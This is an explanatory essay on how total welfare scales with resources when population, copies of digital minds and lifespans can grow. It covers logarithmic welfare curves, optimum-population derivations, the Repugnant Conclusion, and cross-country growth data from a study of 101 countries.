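# How more people, more copies and longer lives make total welfare grow almost in proportion to resources

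## Why a small share may be enough for people, and what more lives would change

Economists and philosophers commonly assume that the more a person has, the less an extra dollar benefits them. Arguments for progressive taxes and foreign aid rest on some version of this assumption. But it concerns one person at one time, and money can also pay for another person to exist or for the same person to live longer. How total welfare grows with total resources is therefore a separate question. It bears on population policy, the value of long lives, and how people might share the world with digital minds, which run on computer hardware. Nobody knows whether such minds could have welfare, but writers on the subject usually assume for argument's sake that some could.

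### One person, twenty doublings

A common assumption in economics is that a person's welfare in a year is ln(c/c0), where c is what she consumes that year, c0 is the consumption at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for her, and ln is the natural logarithm. If c0 is $1,000, a woman who lives on $1,000 a year has a welfare of 0. Doubling her consumption raises it to ln 2, about 0.69. Every later doubling adds the same 0.69, because ln(2c/c0) = ln 2 + ln(c/c0), but each takes twice as much extra money as the one before.

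| Doublings | Income in the year | Welfare in the year | Cost of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | none |
| 1 | $2,000 | 0.69 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | 1.39 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $32,000 | 3.47 | $16,000 |
| 10 | $1,024,000 | 6.93 | $512,000 |
| 20 | $1,048,576,000 | 13.86 | $524,288,000 |

About a million dollars gives her half the welfare that a billion would. Most of the welfare she can get from money in a year therefore comes from the early spending. But a logarithm never levels off, so she would still gain from a twenty-first doubling. The claim that people are easy to satisfy needs an assumption beyond the formula, either that the real curve flattens faster than this one or that few people would mind losing the gains at the top.

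The example already contains the terms that the rest of the subject needs:

- Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. At $4,000 the woman has a welfare of 1.39 in the year.
- Resources are whatever sustains and improves lives: energy, matter, computing hardware, or consumption in money terms. R stands for the whole stock, so ten people on $4,000 each need R = $40,000.
- The zero level, c0, is the consumption at which a period of life has welfare zero for the person living it. Hers is $1,000, and at $500 her welfare would be −0.69.
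- Returns diminish when each further unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. Her second thousand dollars adds 0.69 and her third adds 0.41.
- A total is linear in resources when doubling the resources doubles the total. If $4,000 yields 1.39, then $8,000 has to yield 2.77; spent on her alone in one year, it yields 2.08.

### How far the evidence supports the curve

The best-known recent support comes from the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He asked 33,391 employed adults in the United States, through their phones at random moments, how they felt right then, and collected about 1.7 million answers. Average feeling rose in a straight line with the logarithm of household income, with practically the same slope up to $80,000 a year (0.109) as above it (0.110). An influential earlier study had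 found that day-to-day feelings stop improving at about $75,000. Killingsworth suspects that this result came from the study's questionnaire, which allowed only yes or no answers. More than 70% of the answers from even the poorest group were already at the top of the scale, which left little room for richer people to report feeling better.

Similarly, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within a country, and found no income above which well-being stopped rising. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a later study in which Killingsworth found happiness still rising among millionaires.

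This evidence doesn't quite show what happens when one person's income doubles, because Killingsworth compared different people, who had volunteered for the study. Income was also only weakly correlated with their momentary feelings (0.09) and their satisfaction with life (0.17). Some of the benefit may come from being richer than the neighbours. *Economic development and emotional well-being* cites Richard Easterlin's observation that average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend through decades of growth, and one proposed explanation is social comparison. A doubling may also not be worth the same at every income. In *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, the estimated effect of log income peaks at around $665 a year, close to the World Bank's poverty line, and then shrinks but stays positive. The logarithm is a fair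 approximation over the incomes people actually have, but applying it to incomes of a billion dollars, or to shares of a galaxy, is extrapolation.

A more awkward gap is that surveys can estimate what a doubling adds but not where a life starts to be worth living, since the scale on the phone screen runs from "very bad" to "very good" with no zero marked between them. Population ethicists therefore set the zero by definition. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga call a life neutral, and assign it zero, if it is neither better nor worse for the person leading it than a life without any experiences. They apply the idea to whole lives, and here it also applies to a single year.

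A gamble can help show where the zero level might lie. If the woman cares only about her expected welfare and her zero level is $1,000, she should be indifferent between a certain year at $2,000 and a coin flip between a year at $4,000 and a year of dreamless sleep. Her welfare is 0.69 at $2,000, about half the 1.39 at $4,000, and zero in dreamless sleep. If she would prefer the certain year, as most people probably would, her zero level is below $1,000. The zero level doesn't affect who should get the next dollar when the number of people is fixed, but it matters a great deal when that dollar can bring a new person into existence.

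### Two advantages that humans might have

The flattening curve seems to favour humans when they have to share resources with beings whose demand for them is unlimited. It supports two separate claims that are easy to confuse.

One claim is that people need few resources to be satisfied, so others give up little by compromising with them. Suppose the woman shares $1.05 billion with other claimants, whose total welfare rises in proportion to what they receive. If she takes a million dollars, she gets half the welfare that the entire stock could give her, and they lose about 0.1% of theirs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) relies on a similar difference when it proposes a division that leaves humans 0.01% of all resources. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research group Forethought, extends the point from people to moral outlooks. It recommends setting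 aside a small fraction of resources for views that are easy to satiate, because near-complete success by their standards could take very few resources on a cosmic scale.

The other claim is that the first units of resources given to a human do a great deal of good. Under logarithmic welfare, a further dollar adds roughly 1/c units of welfare, where c is the person's current consumption. It adds a thousandth of a unit for someone on $1,000 and a millionth for someone on $1 million. This thousandfold difference is the standard utilitarian case for redistribution from rich to poor.

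Satisfying humans can require little sacrifice from other claimants even if humans are rather bad at turning resources into welfare, provided the total stock of resources is large enough. Whether the first units given to a human produce more welfare than they would elsewhere depends on who else could use them. A poor human would gain far more from them than a millionaire would. But even the first dollar may produce less welfare for a human than for what Shulman and Bostrom call a super-beneficiary, a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into its own welfare. They imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is as good for each of those minds as for a human, the same energy produces 120 times as much welfare.

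In that situation, giving humans a small share would still take little from everyone else. But it would no longer be the way to produce the most welfare, so its defenders would need another reason for it, such as a bargain, a right, or doubt about which moral theory is correct.

### What more lives would change

The curve in the table describes one person's welfare over one period. If the woman on $4,000 receives another $4,000, her welfare rises by 0.69. If the money instead supports a second person with the same needs, that person has a welfare of 1.39, twice the gain. The difference is much larger with a thousand times the original budget. Spending $4 million on one person in one year yields a welfare of 8.29, about six times what $4,000 yields, while dividing it equally among a thousand people yields 1,386, exactly a thousand times what $4,000 yields for one person. Each person still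 faces diminishing returns, but total welfare grows in proportion to spending because the extra money supports more people instead of increasing one person's budget.

How strongly this favours extra lives depends on the zero level. If it were $100, a second person on $4,000 would add 3.69, while doubling the first person's income would still add 0.69. The higher the zero level, the more income a new person needs before their life adds to total welfare.

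There are at least three ways to start a new curve.

Births are the familiar way to add lives. Each additional child needs enough resources to reach the zero level before their life adds to total welfare, so dividing a stock among as many people as it could keep alive does not maximize the total. A short calculation proves that if a planner can freely choose both the number of people and their incomes, the largest possible total under logarithmic welfare is proportional to resources, R.

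Copying would be the digital counterpart of birth. Software can be reproduced quickly and exactly if the hardware is available, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that populations of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. Unlike a newborn, however, an exact copy might be another instance of the original person and not somebody new, as they acknowledge. Anyone who thinks so has to decide whether running the same happy hour twice adds more welfare than running it once.

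Resources could also go towards longer lives. If welfare simply adds up over the years, an extra year at $4,000 adds another 1.39 without increasing the population. But *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) treats the number of lives and their length as separate dimensions of a future, and allows for the possibility that lifetime welfare grows more slowly than lifetime length. In that case, many lives of moderate length could produce a larger total than a few extremely long ones.

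The possibility of copies and longer lives challenges the idea that a small share of resources would satisfy people, even people who aren't altruistic. Forethought points out that someone can coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. No small share is enough for someone with these preferences, because half the resources would provide only half of what they want. Nobody knows how many people would have such preferences once technology made copies and much longer lives possible. Present-day spending is weak evidence either way, because nobody can yet buy a copy of themselves or an extra thousand years of life.

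The claim about the first units is weaker for a different reason. A poor human's first dollars add more welfare than a rich human's millionth, but if resources can keep creating newcomers, there is always someone else whose first dollars would also add a lot. Spending on the human then has to be compared with spending those first dollars on a newcomer.

### Whether a larger total is a better outcome

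The arithmetic so far covers only the size of the total. Whether a larger total makes an outcome better is a question for population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Greaves sets out the main answers in *Population axiology*. Suppose ten people have a lifetime welfare of 2 each, and an eleventh person could exist with a welfare of 1 without making the ten worse off.

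- On the total view an outcome is better the larger the sum of everyone's welfare, so the newcomer improves it by 1.
- On a critical-level view a new life improves the outcome only by the amount its welfare exceeds a set threshold, so with a threshold of 1.5 the newcomer makes things worse by 0.5.
- On the average view an outcome is better the higher the average welfare, and the newcomer lowers the average from 2 to 1.91.
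- On a variable-value view extra lives add value, but less and less as the population grows, so a good life counts for more as an addition to ten people than to ten billion.
- On a person-affecting view what matters is how people who exist anyway fare, and creating the newcomer is not in itself an improvement.

Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson on the last of these: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

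Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive views, on which the value of a world is a sum of contributions from each of its members, from non-additive ones. The total and critical-level views are additive, and the average and variable-value views are not. If a thousand settlements each hold the same number of people living equally good lives, they are together worth a thousand times as much as one settlement on the total view, but only as much as one on the average view.

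A person-affecting view excludes people added by new births, and presumably new digital people as well. It has no such reason to exclude longer lives, because the extra years go to someone who exists anyway. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind that already exists could similarly use more hardware to run faster, and so fit more years of experience into one calendar year. They expect its gains to be close to linear in its spending at modest speeds.

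## One stock of resources and any number of people

Suppose a planner has a stock of resources, R, to spend in one year and can choose how many people, N, will live on it. Everyone has the same welfare curve u(c), where c is a person's consumption. In *Optimum population size*, Greaves compares such a stock to manna from heaven, because its size doesn't depend on how many people there are to work. This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the best population size easier to derive.

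1. For any given number of people, equal shares produce the largest total, because returns diminish. So each person gets c = R/N, and total welfare is N·u(R/N).
2. Since N = R/c, total welfare also equals R × u(c)/c. The fraction u(c)/c is the welfare that each unit of resources produces when everyone consumes c.
3. The size of the stock doesn't appear in that fraction. A planner who wants the largest total should therefore pick the consumption level at which u(c)/c is highest, whether the stock is large or small. Call this level c*.
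4. The best population is then R/c*, and the best total is R × u(c*)/c*. If R doubles, the population and the total both double, and each person lives exactly as well as before.

The result also follows without algebra. With twice the stock, the planner can create two copies of the best population for the original stock, so the best total at least doubles. It can't more than double, because half of the larger population, living on half of the larger stock, would then have a higher total than the best that the original stock allows. The argument also works if N counts years of life, provided welfare adds up over the years.

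A newcomer gains u(c) by existing. She also takes c units of resources from other people, who lose about u′(c) of welfare for each unit, or c·u′(c) in total. The planner should keep adding people until the gain equals the loss, so c* is the value of c at which u(c) = c·u′(c).

Under logarithmic welfare, c·u′(c) equals 1 at every level of consumption, so adding a person lowers the others' combined welfare by one unit. Adding people therefore raises total welfare until a newcomer's own welfare has fallen to 1. At that point each person consumes e·c0, about 2.72 times the zero level, and total welfare is R/(e·c0). If resources are measured in thousands of dollars and the zero level is $1,000, then c0 = 1 and a budget of $1 million is R = 1,000.

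| People | Consumption each when R = 1,000 | Total welfare when R = 1,000 | Total welfare when R = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 46.1 | 53.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 230.3 | 299.6 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 367.9 | 623.0 |
| 736 | 1.36 | 225.6 | 735.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 693.1 |

If the population stays at ten, doubling the budget adds only 15% to the total. If the planner can choose the population each time, doubling the budget also doubles the best total, from 368 to 736. An inexact choice still comes close to the maximum. With R = 1,000, populations of 250 and 500 both give a total of about 347, or 94% of the maximum.

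Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, does the same calculation with a zero level of $1.25 a day, then the United Nations' line for extreme poverty, and finds that the best consumption is $3.40 a day. He also shows what happens if people don't share equally. Suppose half the population gets 1.5 times the average and the other half gets 0.5 times. With logarithmic welfare, this lowers average welfare by 0.14 units, so the best population and total welfare for R = 1,000 both fall from 368 to about 319. The total is still proportional to R, because a constant degree of inequality lowers the welfare from each unit of resources by the same amount whether the stock is large or small.

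### Other welfare curves

Real people may be easier to satisfy than the logarithm implies. For example, a person's welfare might be u = 1 − c0/c, which is zero when consumption c equals c0 and stays below 1 however much the person consumes. If ten people share 1,000 units and c0 = 1, their total welfare is 9.9, and doubling the stock raises it only to 9.95. But if the number of people can vary, the total is highest when each person consumes 2c0 and has a welfare of 0.5, which gives a total of R/(4c0). With R = 1,000, that is 500 people and a total of 250. Doubling the stock still doubles the total, despite the ceiling on each person's welfare, because the larger stock supports twice as many people.

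Economists often use a family of curves in which doubling a person's consumption divides the value of her next dollar by 2^η. The logarithm has η = 1, and the curve with a ceiling has η = 2. For other values, the best consumption is η^(1/(η−1)) times the zero level. Greaves takes 1.5 to 4 as the plausible range for η, which puts the best consumption at from 2.25 down to about 1.6 times the zero level. The best population is therefore poorer when returns diminish faster. In *Birth and Death*, the economist Dasgupta notes that the best living standard sinks to the zero level as η grows without bound. So on the total view, people being easy to satisfy is a reason to have more of them, and it doesn't leave resources to spare.

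A small, rich population could be best only if the welfare curve had an odd shape. Atkinson shows that a curve made of two straight lines can make any population optimal, however small. For example, the best consumption per person would be $100,000 if every dollar from $1,000 to $100,000 were worth the same and every dollar after that were worth less. But such a curve would have no diminishing returns over a range of incomes where Killingsworth found that feelings rise only with the logarithm of income.

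With some curves there is no best population, because the planner can always raise total welfare by adding people, even though each person then consumes less. If u = √c, a person's welfare is positive at any consumption above zero, and N people sharing R equally have a total of √(RN). When R = 1,000, ten people have a total of 100, a thousand people have 1,000, and 100,000 people, with a hundredth of a unit each, have 10,000.

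A fixed resource requirement per person stops this. Suppose each person needs F units of resources just to exist, and consuming c units beyond that gives her welfare of √c. The total is then R√c/(F + c), which is highest when c = F, and the best total is R/(2√F). With R = 1,000 and F = 1, that is 500 people and a total of 500. If F is only 0.01, it is 50,000 people and a total of 5,000. The best total is again proportional to R, but the welfare produced per unit of resources depends heavily on F.

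The curve u = ln(1 + c) is a borderline case. With R = 1,000, the total is 693 for a thousand people, 953 for ten thousand and 995 for a hundred thousand, and it approaches 1,000 without reaching it. No population size maximizes the total, but its limit is still proportional to R.

### When population grows more slowly than resources

In the derivation, the population doubles whenever resources do, but a real population might grow more slowly. Suppose population is proportional to R to the power a, where R is the stock of resources. Population then grows in proportion to resources if a = 1 and doesn't grow if a = 0. Let ε be the elasticity of individual welfare, the percentage by which a person's welfare rises when her consumption rises by 1%. If resources rise by 1%, there are about a% more people, and each has about (1 − a)% more to consume, which raises her welfare by about (1 − a)ε%.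 Total welfare therefore has an elasticity of a + (1 − a)ε.

Under logarithmic welfare, ε is 1 divided by the person's welfare. For the ten people in the example, who each consume 100 times the zero level, ε is 0.22.

| a | Elasticity of total welfare | Gain when resources double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

Over long periods, a matters more than ε. If a is below 1, people keep getting richer, ε keeps falling, and the elasticity of the total falls towards a. With a = 0.9, a thousandfold increase in resources would eventually multiply the total by roughly 500. That is far short of proportional growth, but much closer to it than to the growth a fixed population would get.

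Near the best population, the value of a hardly matters. At the best population ε equals 1, so the formula gives an elasticity of 1 for any a. A small amount of extra resources therefore does as much good if the 368 people consume it as if it supports newcomers. Larger amounts do more good if they support newcomers. Doubling the stock while keeping 368 people adds only 69% to total welfare.

### What could break the proportionality

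The argument about two copies assumes that a world with twice the resources has room for two copies of the original, and that neither interferes with the other. These assumptions could fail in several ways.

A cap on the number of people would make total welfare grow much more slowly than resources. If no more than 368 people can exist, for legal or biological reasons, then a thousandfold increase in resources R, from 1,000 to a million, raises total welfare only about eightfold, from 368 to about 2,910. Without the cap, it would reach almost 368,000.

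The highest possible total welfare also stops being proportional to energy when another input is fixed. Suppose that producing consumption goods takes land as well as energy, and that doubling the energy without adding land raises output by 60%. The highest possible total then also rises by 60%, in proportion to output.

Crowding can also lower welfare directly, even if each person's consumption stays the same. Greaves expects average welfare to rise with population at first, because a tiny society can't support specialised work such as printing or advanced medicine. She expects it to fall later because of overcrowding and pollution. It is hard to say where the fall begins. She cites a survey of 65 estimates of how many people the Earth could support, in which half the estimates lay between 5 and 14 billion but a third were above 20 billion. Crowding also depends on what the extra resources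 are. A second Earth would let the population double without making either planet more crowded, but doubling the energy supply on this one might not.

Shared ideas work in the opposite direction. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, contrasts a hammer, which benefits one user, with a recorded song, which can benefit everyone who wants to hear it. Scientific discoveries, medicines and software designs are like the song. A larger population produces more of them, and each one helps more people. Suppose people start at e·c0, and doubling both resources and population also produces enough new ideas to make everyone's consumption worth 10% more. Each person's welfare then rises from 1 to about 1.1, and total welfare rises by 119% instead of 100%.

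It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. Ord himself doubts that twice as many people would get twice as much value from ideas, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first and people only have time for so many books and films. Atkinson adds that inventors build on each other's work, so a larger country may only get further with an unproductive line of research. He also quotes a review of whether larger economies innovate faster, which found the limited evidence "inconsistent". It would therefore be rash to count on total welfare growing faster than resources, though ideas might offset some of the losses from crowding.

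### Sidgwick, Meade and Dasgupta

The idea of maximizing the number of people times their average welfare is much older than the discussion of digital minds. Sidgwick pointed out in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, that utilitarians had largely overlooked what to do if a larger population would be less happy on average. Economists of Malthus's school often assumed that population should stop growing where average happiness is highest. Sidgwick replied that if total happiness is the goal, one has to weigh what the additional people gain against what the others lose, so population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum.

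With a fixed stock of resources, average welfare is highest when one person has everything. In the example, that person has a welfare of 6.9, whereas total welfare is highest with 368 people.

Sidgwick assumed that human life contains more pleasure than pain on average, citing as evidence that most people act as if death were one of the worst evils. He admitted that such an exact rule looks absurd next to the rough guesses anyone could make, but he thought it was worth stating because rough reasoning goes better if people keep in mind the calculation they would make with perfect information.

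The economist John Quiggin does not consider this step an improvement. In the Crooked Timber blog post *Utilitarianism* (2026), he argues that the earlier utilitarians were concerned with the existing population and the children who would actually be born, not with hypothetical extra people who might raise the sum. This fits Sidgwick's remark that his predecessors had overlooked the question. Quiggin's objection doesn't change the arithmetic, because he is arguing that the total is the wrong thing for the planner to maximize.

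According to Greaves, most early economists who wrote about the optimum population used average welfare as their standard, while James Meade in 1955 and Dasgupta in 1969 developed economic models based on total welfare. Meade accounted for newcomers' work. Under the resulting rule, Atkinson explains, an extra person reduces what is left for others only by what she consumes minus what she adds to production. If a newcomer produces half of what she consumes, then under logarithmic welfare she lowers the others' total welfare by 0.5 units instead of 1. The planner should then keep adding people until each consumes only 1.65 times the zero level. The best population is therefore larger and poorer when people are productive than when goods appear without work. Atkinson notes that if machines did the conventional work, the best population would be smaller.

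Dasgupta added time and saving. In his model, as Greaves reports it, people can consume what they produce or invest it to produce more later. If doubling both capital and population doubles output, population grows at a constant rate under the best policy, and it grows without limit if that rate is positive. If output less than doubles, which is more realistic on a finite planet, population settles at a constant level. Once it settles, the ratio of consumption to the zero level is the same as in the simple case of a fixed stock.

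### Whether the best population is too poor

Moving from ten people on $100,000 a year to 368 people on about $2,700 raises total welfare from 46 to 368 but cuts each person's welfare from 4.6 to 1. Many people would consider this a change for the worse.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the extreme form of this worry in 1984 and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". In Ord's example, a thousand times as many people with lives a hundredth as good have ten times the total welfare.

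Giving extra weight to people with low welfare favours a larger population with less consumption each. If the planner does this by adding up the square roots of everyone's welfare instead of welfare itself, the best consumption per person under the logarithmic curve falls from 2.72 to 1.65 times the zero level. Atkinson quotes Dasgupta as saying that he had long known of this kind of result and still found it puzzling. A critical-level view favours fewer and richer people, because it counts only the welfare above its threshold.

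One reply is that nobody who accepts the total view would have to bring about Parfit's larger population in practice. His comparison ignores the resources needed to support people. Suppose the alternative to the 368 people is a population in which everyone has a welfare of just 0.01. Matching the total welfare of the 368 would take about 36,800 people, who would use around 37 times the original stock. The same resources could instead support about 13,700 people at e·c0, with a total welfare 37 times as high. Greaves therefore distinguishes the theoretical Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies, from a practical one about populations that could actually exist, which it implies only under special assumptions.

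This reply is good, but it depends on each extra life requiring substantial resources. With the square-root curve and a very small fixed requirement per person, the best population would consist of a huge number of people with very little welfare each. The reply also doesn't help with the milder trade between ten people and 368, which is feasible by assumption.

How bad that milder trade seems depends largely on what life at the zero level is like. The figure of $2,700 a year, which most readers will picture as serious poverty, comes from setting the zero level at $1,000. If life only became worth living at $20,000, the best consumption would be about $54,000. Dasgupta argues that Sidgwick misinterpreted the zero level, and that this may be why philosophers find it repugnant that Sidgwick's theory seems to favor births so strongly. But Dasgupta doesn't accept the simple total either. He proposes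 a theory in which the ranking of outcomes depends on which generation is judging them, and finds that it recommends a smaller population and a higher standard of living than Sidgwick's does.

In their joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors argue that population ethics has given Parfit's problem too much attention. They agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that the problem is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about which of several arguments support their position.

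Some of them distrust the intuition. People can't really imagine the difference between a billion lives and a trillion, and they may picture themselves among the lucky few in the smaller population. They may also mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. That mistake is possible in the milder trade too, but the difficulty of imagining large numbers matters less there, since anyone can picture 10 people and 368 people.

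Others point out that rival theories have similar problems. Formal proofs show that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy certain other conditions that seem hard to give up. Even on the average view, it can be better to add many poor lives than a few excellent ones when other people already exist. Suppose that a million people have a welfare of −10 each. Adding a thousand people with a welfare of 100 raises the average to about −9.9, while adding a million people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 0.1, raises it to about −5.

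Another argument is that the problem may not be well defined, because it assumes that one can tell whether a life is worth living before deciding whether adding it makes the world better. Anyone who accepts this argument should also be suspicious of c0, since the best consumption in every example with a positive zero level is a multiple of c0.

Zuber and colleagues report that in 2017 Parfit called his original reasoning a mistake, because an implausible conclusion isn't enough reason to reject a strong argument.

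## Population growth in 101 countries since 1960

Between 1960 and 2019, total consumption grew about ninefold in Mexico and eightfold in Japan. Mexico's population and consumption per person both tripled, while Japan's population grew by only 30% and its consumption per person rose sixfold. Economists usually count Japan as the success because they measure growth per person, but on the total view the additional Mexicans count too.

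Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, measure how much of the growth in total welfare in 101 countries came from more people and how much from people becoming richer. They define total welfare in a year as N·u(c), the number of people times the welfare of each. They object that growth economists have almost always used the per-person measure without checking how much depends on that choice, but they don't argue that the total view is correct.

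### The value of a year of life

If the population grows by 1% and everyone consumes as much as before, total welfare grows by 1%. If everyone's consumption grows by 1% instead, total welfare usually grows by less. Adhami and colleagues define v(c) as the percentage growth in consumption that adds as much to total welfare as 1% more people:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the welfare of one more person living for a year, and u′(c) is the welfare from one more dollar. The ratio u(c)/u′(c) is the dollar value of a year of life, and dividing it by c expresses that value in years of consumption.

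The estimate of what a year of life is worth in the United States starts from the extra pay workers want for taking risks. If each wants $740 to face an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $7.4 million for one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses that figure, in 2006 prices. A middle-aged American in 2006 could expect to live about 40 more years, so each year was worth about $185,000. That is 4.87 times consumption per person, which was $38,000 including government services.

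Good estimates are scarce for other countries and periods, so Adhami and colleagues assume logarithmic welfare and extrapolate from the American figure. Under that assumption, v(c) equals ln(c/c0), which is the person's own welfare. The average American in 2006 therefore had a welfare of 4.87. In 2019, the values ranged from just under 2 in Ethiopia to 5 in the United States.

### How fast total welfare grew

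Welfare growth in consumption-equivalent units is population growth multiplied by v(c), plus growth in consumption per person. It is how fast consumption per person would have had to grow, with a constant population, to produce the same rise in total welfare.

In these units, welfare grew by 6.2% a year in the average country, against 2.1% for consumption per person. Population grew by 1.8% a year, v averaged 2.7, and population growth accounted for about two-thirds of welfare growth. Mexico rises from the 36th percentile of countries by growth in consumption per person to the 88th by growth in welfare, while China falls from around the 90th to the 45th. Japan is at the 32nd percentile by welfare growth and Germany at the 11th. The abstract of a November 2025 version still reports welfare growth of more than 6% a year, against 2% for consumption per person. *Research Papers by Charles I.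 Jones* lists that version as conditionally accepted by a journal.

Consumption-equivalent units are not units of welfare, so growth in these units can exceed growth in total consumption, which was about 3.9% a year in the average country, without welfare growing faster than resources. In the United States, welfare grew by 6.5% a year in consumption-equivalent units. A 6.5% rise in consumption adds about 0.065 to a person's welfare, which averaged 4.4 over the period, so total welfare itself grew by about 1.5% a year.

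Dividing by v gives the growth of total welfare itself, which is population growth plus 1/v times consumption growth. Adhami and colleagues call this growth in population-equivalent units and include it as a robustness check. The last two columns below apply their formula to the averages they report for each country. These columns are approximate because v changed over the period. Growth rates are in percent a year.

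| Country | Population | Consumption per person | Average v | Consumption-equivalent welfare | Total consumption | Total welfare | Total welfare growth ÷ total consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| South Africa | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| United States | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| China | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 0.67 |
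| Japan | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Germany | 0.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Average of 101 countries | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.66 |

If total welfare had grown in proportion to resources, the last column would show 1 everywhere. In a country with the average figures, total welfare grew about two-thirds as fast as total consumption, so it rose by nearly 60% when total consumption doubled. With a constant population, the same doubling would have raised it by only about a quarter. Over the whole period, total consumption grew almost as much in Japan as in Mexico, but total welfare roughly doubled in Japan and more than quadrupled in Mexico.

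China's fall in the rankings depends on the units. Its total welfare grows faster than that of any other country in the table, because people who start out poor gain proportionally more from a given rise in consumption. Across all the countries, the correlation between the two measures of welfare growth is only 0.50. The share of growth that comes from population is the same in either unit, so it is more reliable than the rankings.

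The growth rates also depend on the welfare curve. Average growth in consumption-equivalent units, weighted by population, is 5.9% a year in the baseline. It falls to 4.4% if the value of an American life is halved, and rises to 15.8% if returns diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. When Adhami and colleagues include parents' leisure and their concern for their children, growth falls in all six countries with suitable data. It falls most in Mexico, from 6.5% to 3.4% a year between 2006 and 2019, because parents had less leisure and fewer children, and invested little more in each child.

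*What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), an online calculator from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a version of this approach to put a monetary value on policies that affect growth.

### Extrapolating the American curve

The monetary value people place on their own survival implies a level of consumption at which welfare is zero, c0, which happiness surveys can't identify. If the average American had a welfare of 4.87 at a consumption of $38,000 a year, then c0 is $38,000 divided by e^4.87, or about $292 a year. The consumption that maximizes total welfare from a fixed stock of resources is e times c0, or about $793 a year.

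The resources that Americans consumed in 2006 could support about 48 times as many people at $793 each, which means more than 14 billion people instead of roughly 300 million at $38,000 each. Each person would have a welfare of 1 instead of 4.87, but total welfare would be about 10 times as large.

Adhami and colleagues do not make this extrapolation. They stress that their results require the total view to hold only for the births and deaths that actually occurred between 1960 and 2019, not for arbitrary expansions of the population. The wage data come from people choosing between jobs in a rich country, so we can learn little from them about life on $793.

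Other curves that fit the American data, or a lower value of life, produce very different results. As before, η measures how fast returns diminish.

| Curve | Zero level | Best consumption | People multiplied by | Total welfare multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, v = 4.87 | $292 | $793 | 48 | 9.8 |
| η = 1, v = 2.4 | $3,447 | $9,371 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| η = 2, v = 4.87 | $6,474 | $12,947 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

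Adhami and colleagues have a reason to reject the last two curves in this simple form. In 1960, the average person would have had negative welfare in 84 of the 101 countries under the curve with η = 2, and in 67 under the one with v = 2.4. They find the negative values for η = 2 hard to reconcile with what people in poor countries pay to avoid dying. Someone who would pay to go on living presumably doesn't think the next year would be worse than nothing. But people may also want to survive for their children's sake, or because they fear death, so the payments don't prove that the year itself is good for them.

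By contrast, a curve with η = 2/3 that is fitted to the American figure assigns a welfare of 1.87 to a person who consumes nothing, so it gives no best population, like the square-root curve. This result isn't realistic, because people can't survive without consuming anything.

The evidence therefore does not show how much larger the best total is than the total existing people get from the same resources. In the table, the ratio between the two ranges from less than two to ten.

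The curve may also have shifted over time. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer living standards from changes in the value Americans put on their lives. On one estimate, lifetime welfare has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed curve implies that it roughly doubled. If they are right, total welfare has kept up with resources better than the 0.47 for the United States suggests. But they also show that the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. With a rate four percentage points higher, lifetime welfare would appear to have fallen by more than half.

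### Fewer births as incomes rise

People in rich countries could afford to raise far more children than they do. Jones notes that women in high-income countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to maintain the population without immigration. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, expect the world's population to peak later this century and then decline. They also observe that fertility fell as incomes grew over the past century.

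In the figures that Adhami and colleagues use, China's population growth fell from 2.3% a year in the 1960s to 0.5% in the 2010s, while sub-Saharan Africa's stayed just above 2.5%. Japan's population shrank by about 0.15% a year in the 2010s, while its consumption per person grew by 0.4%. In consumption-equivalent units, the population decline outweighed the growth in consumption, so Japanese welfare fell by 0.3% a year.

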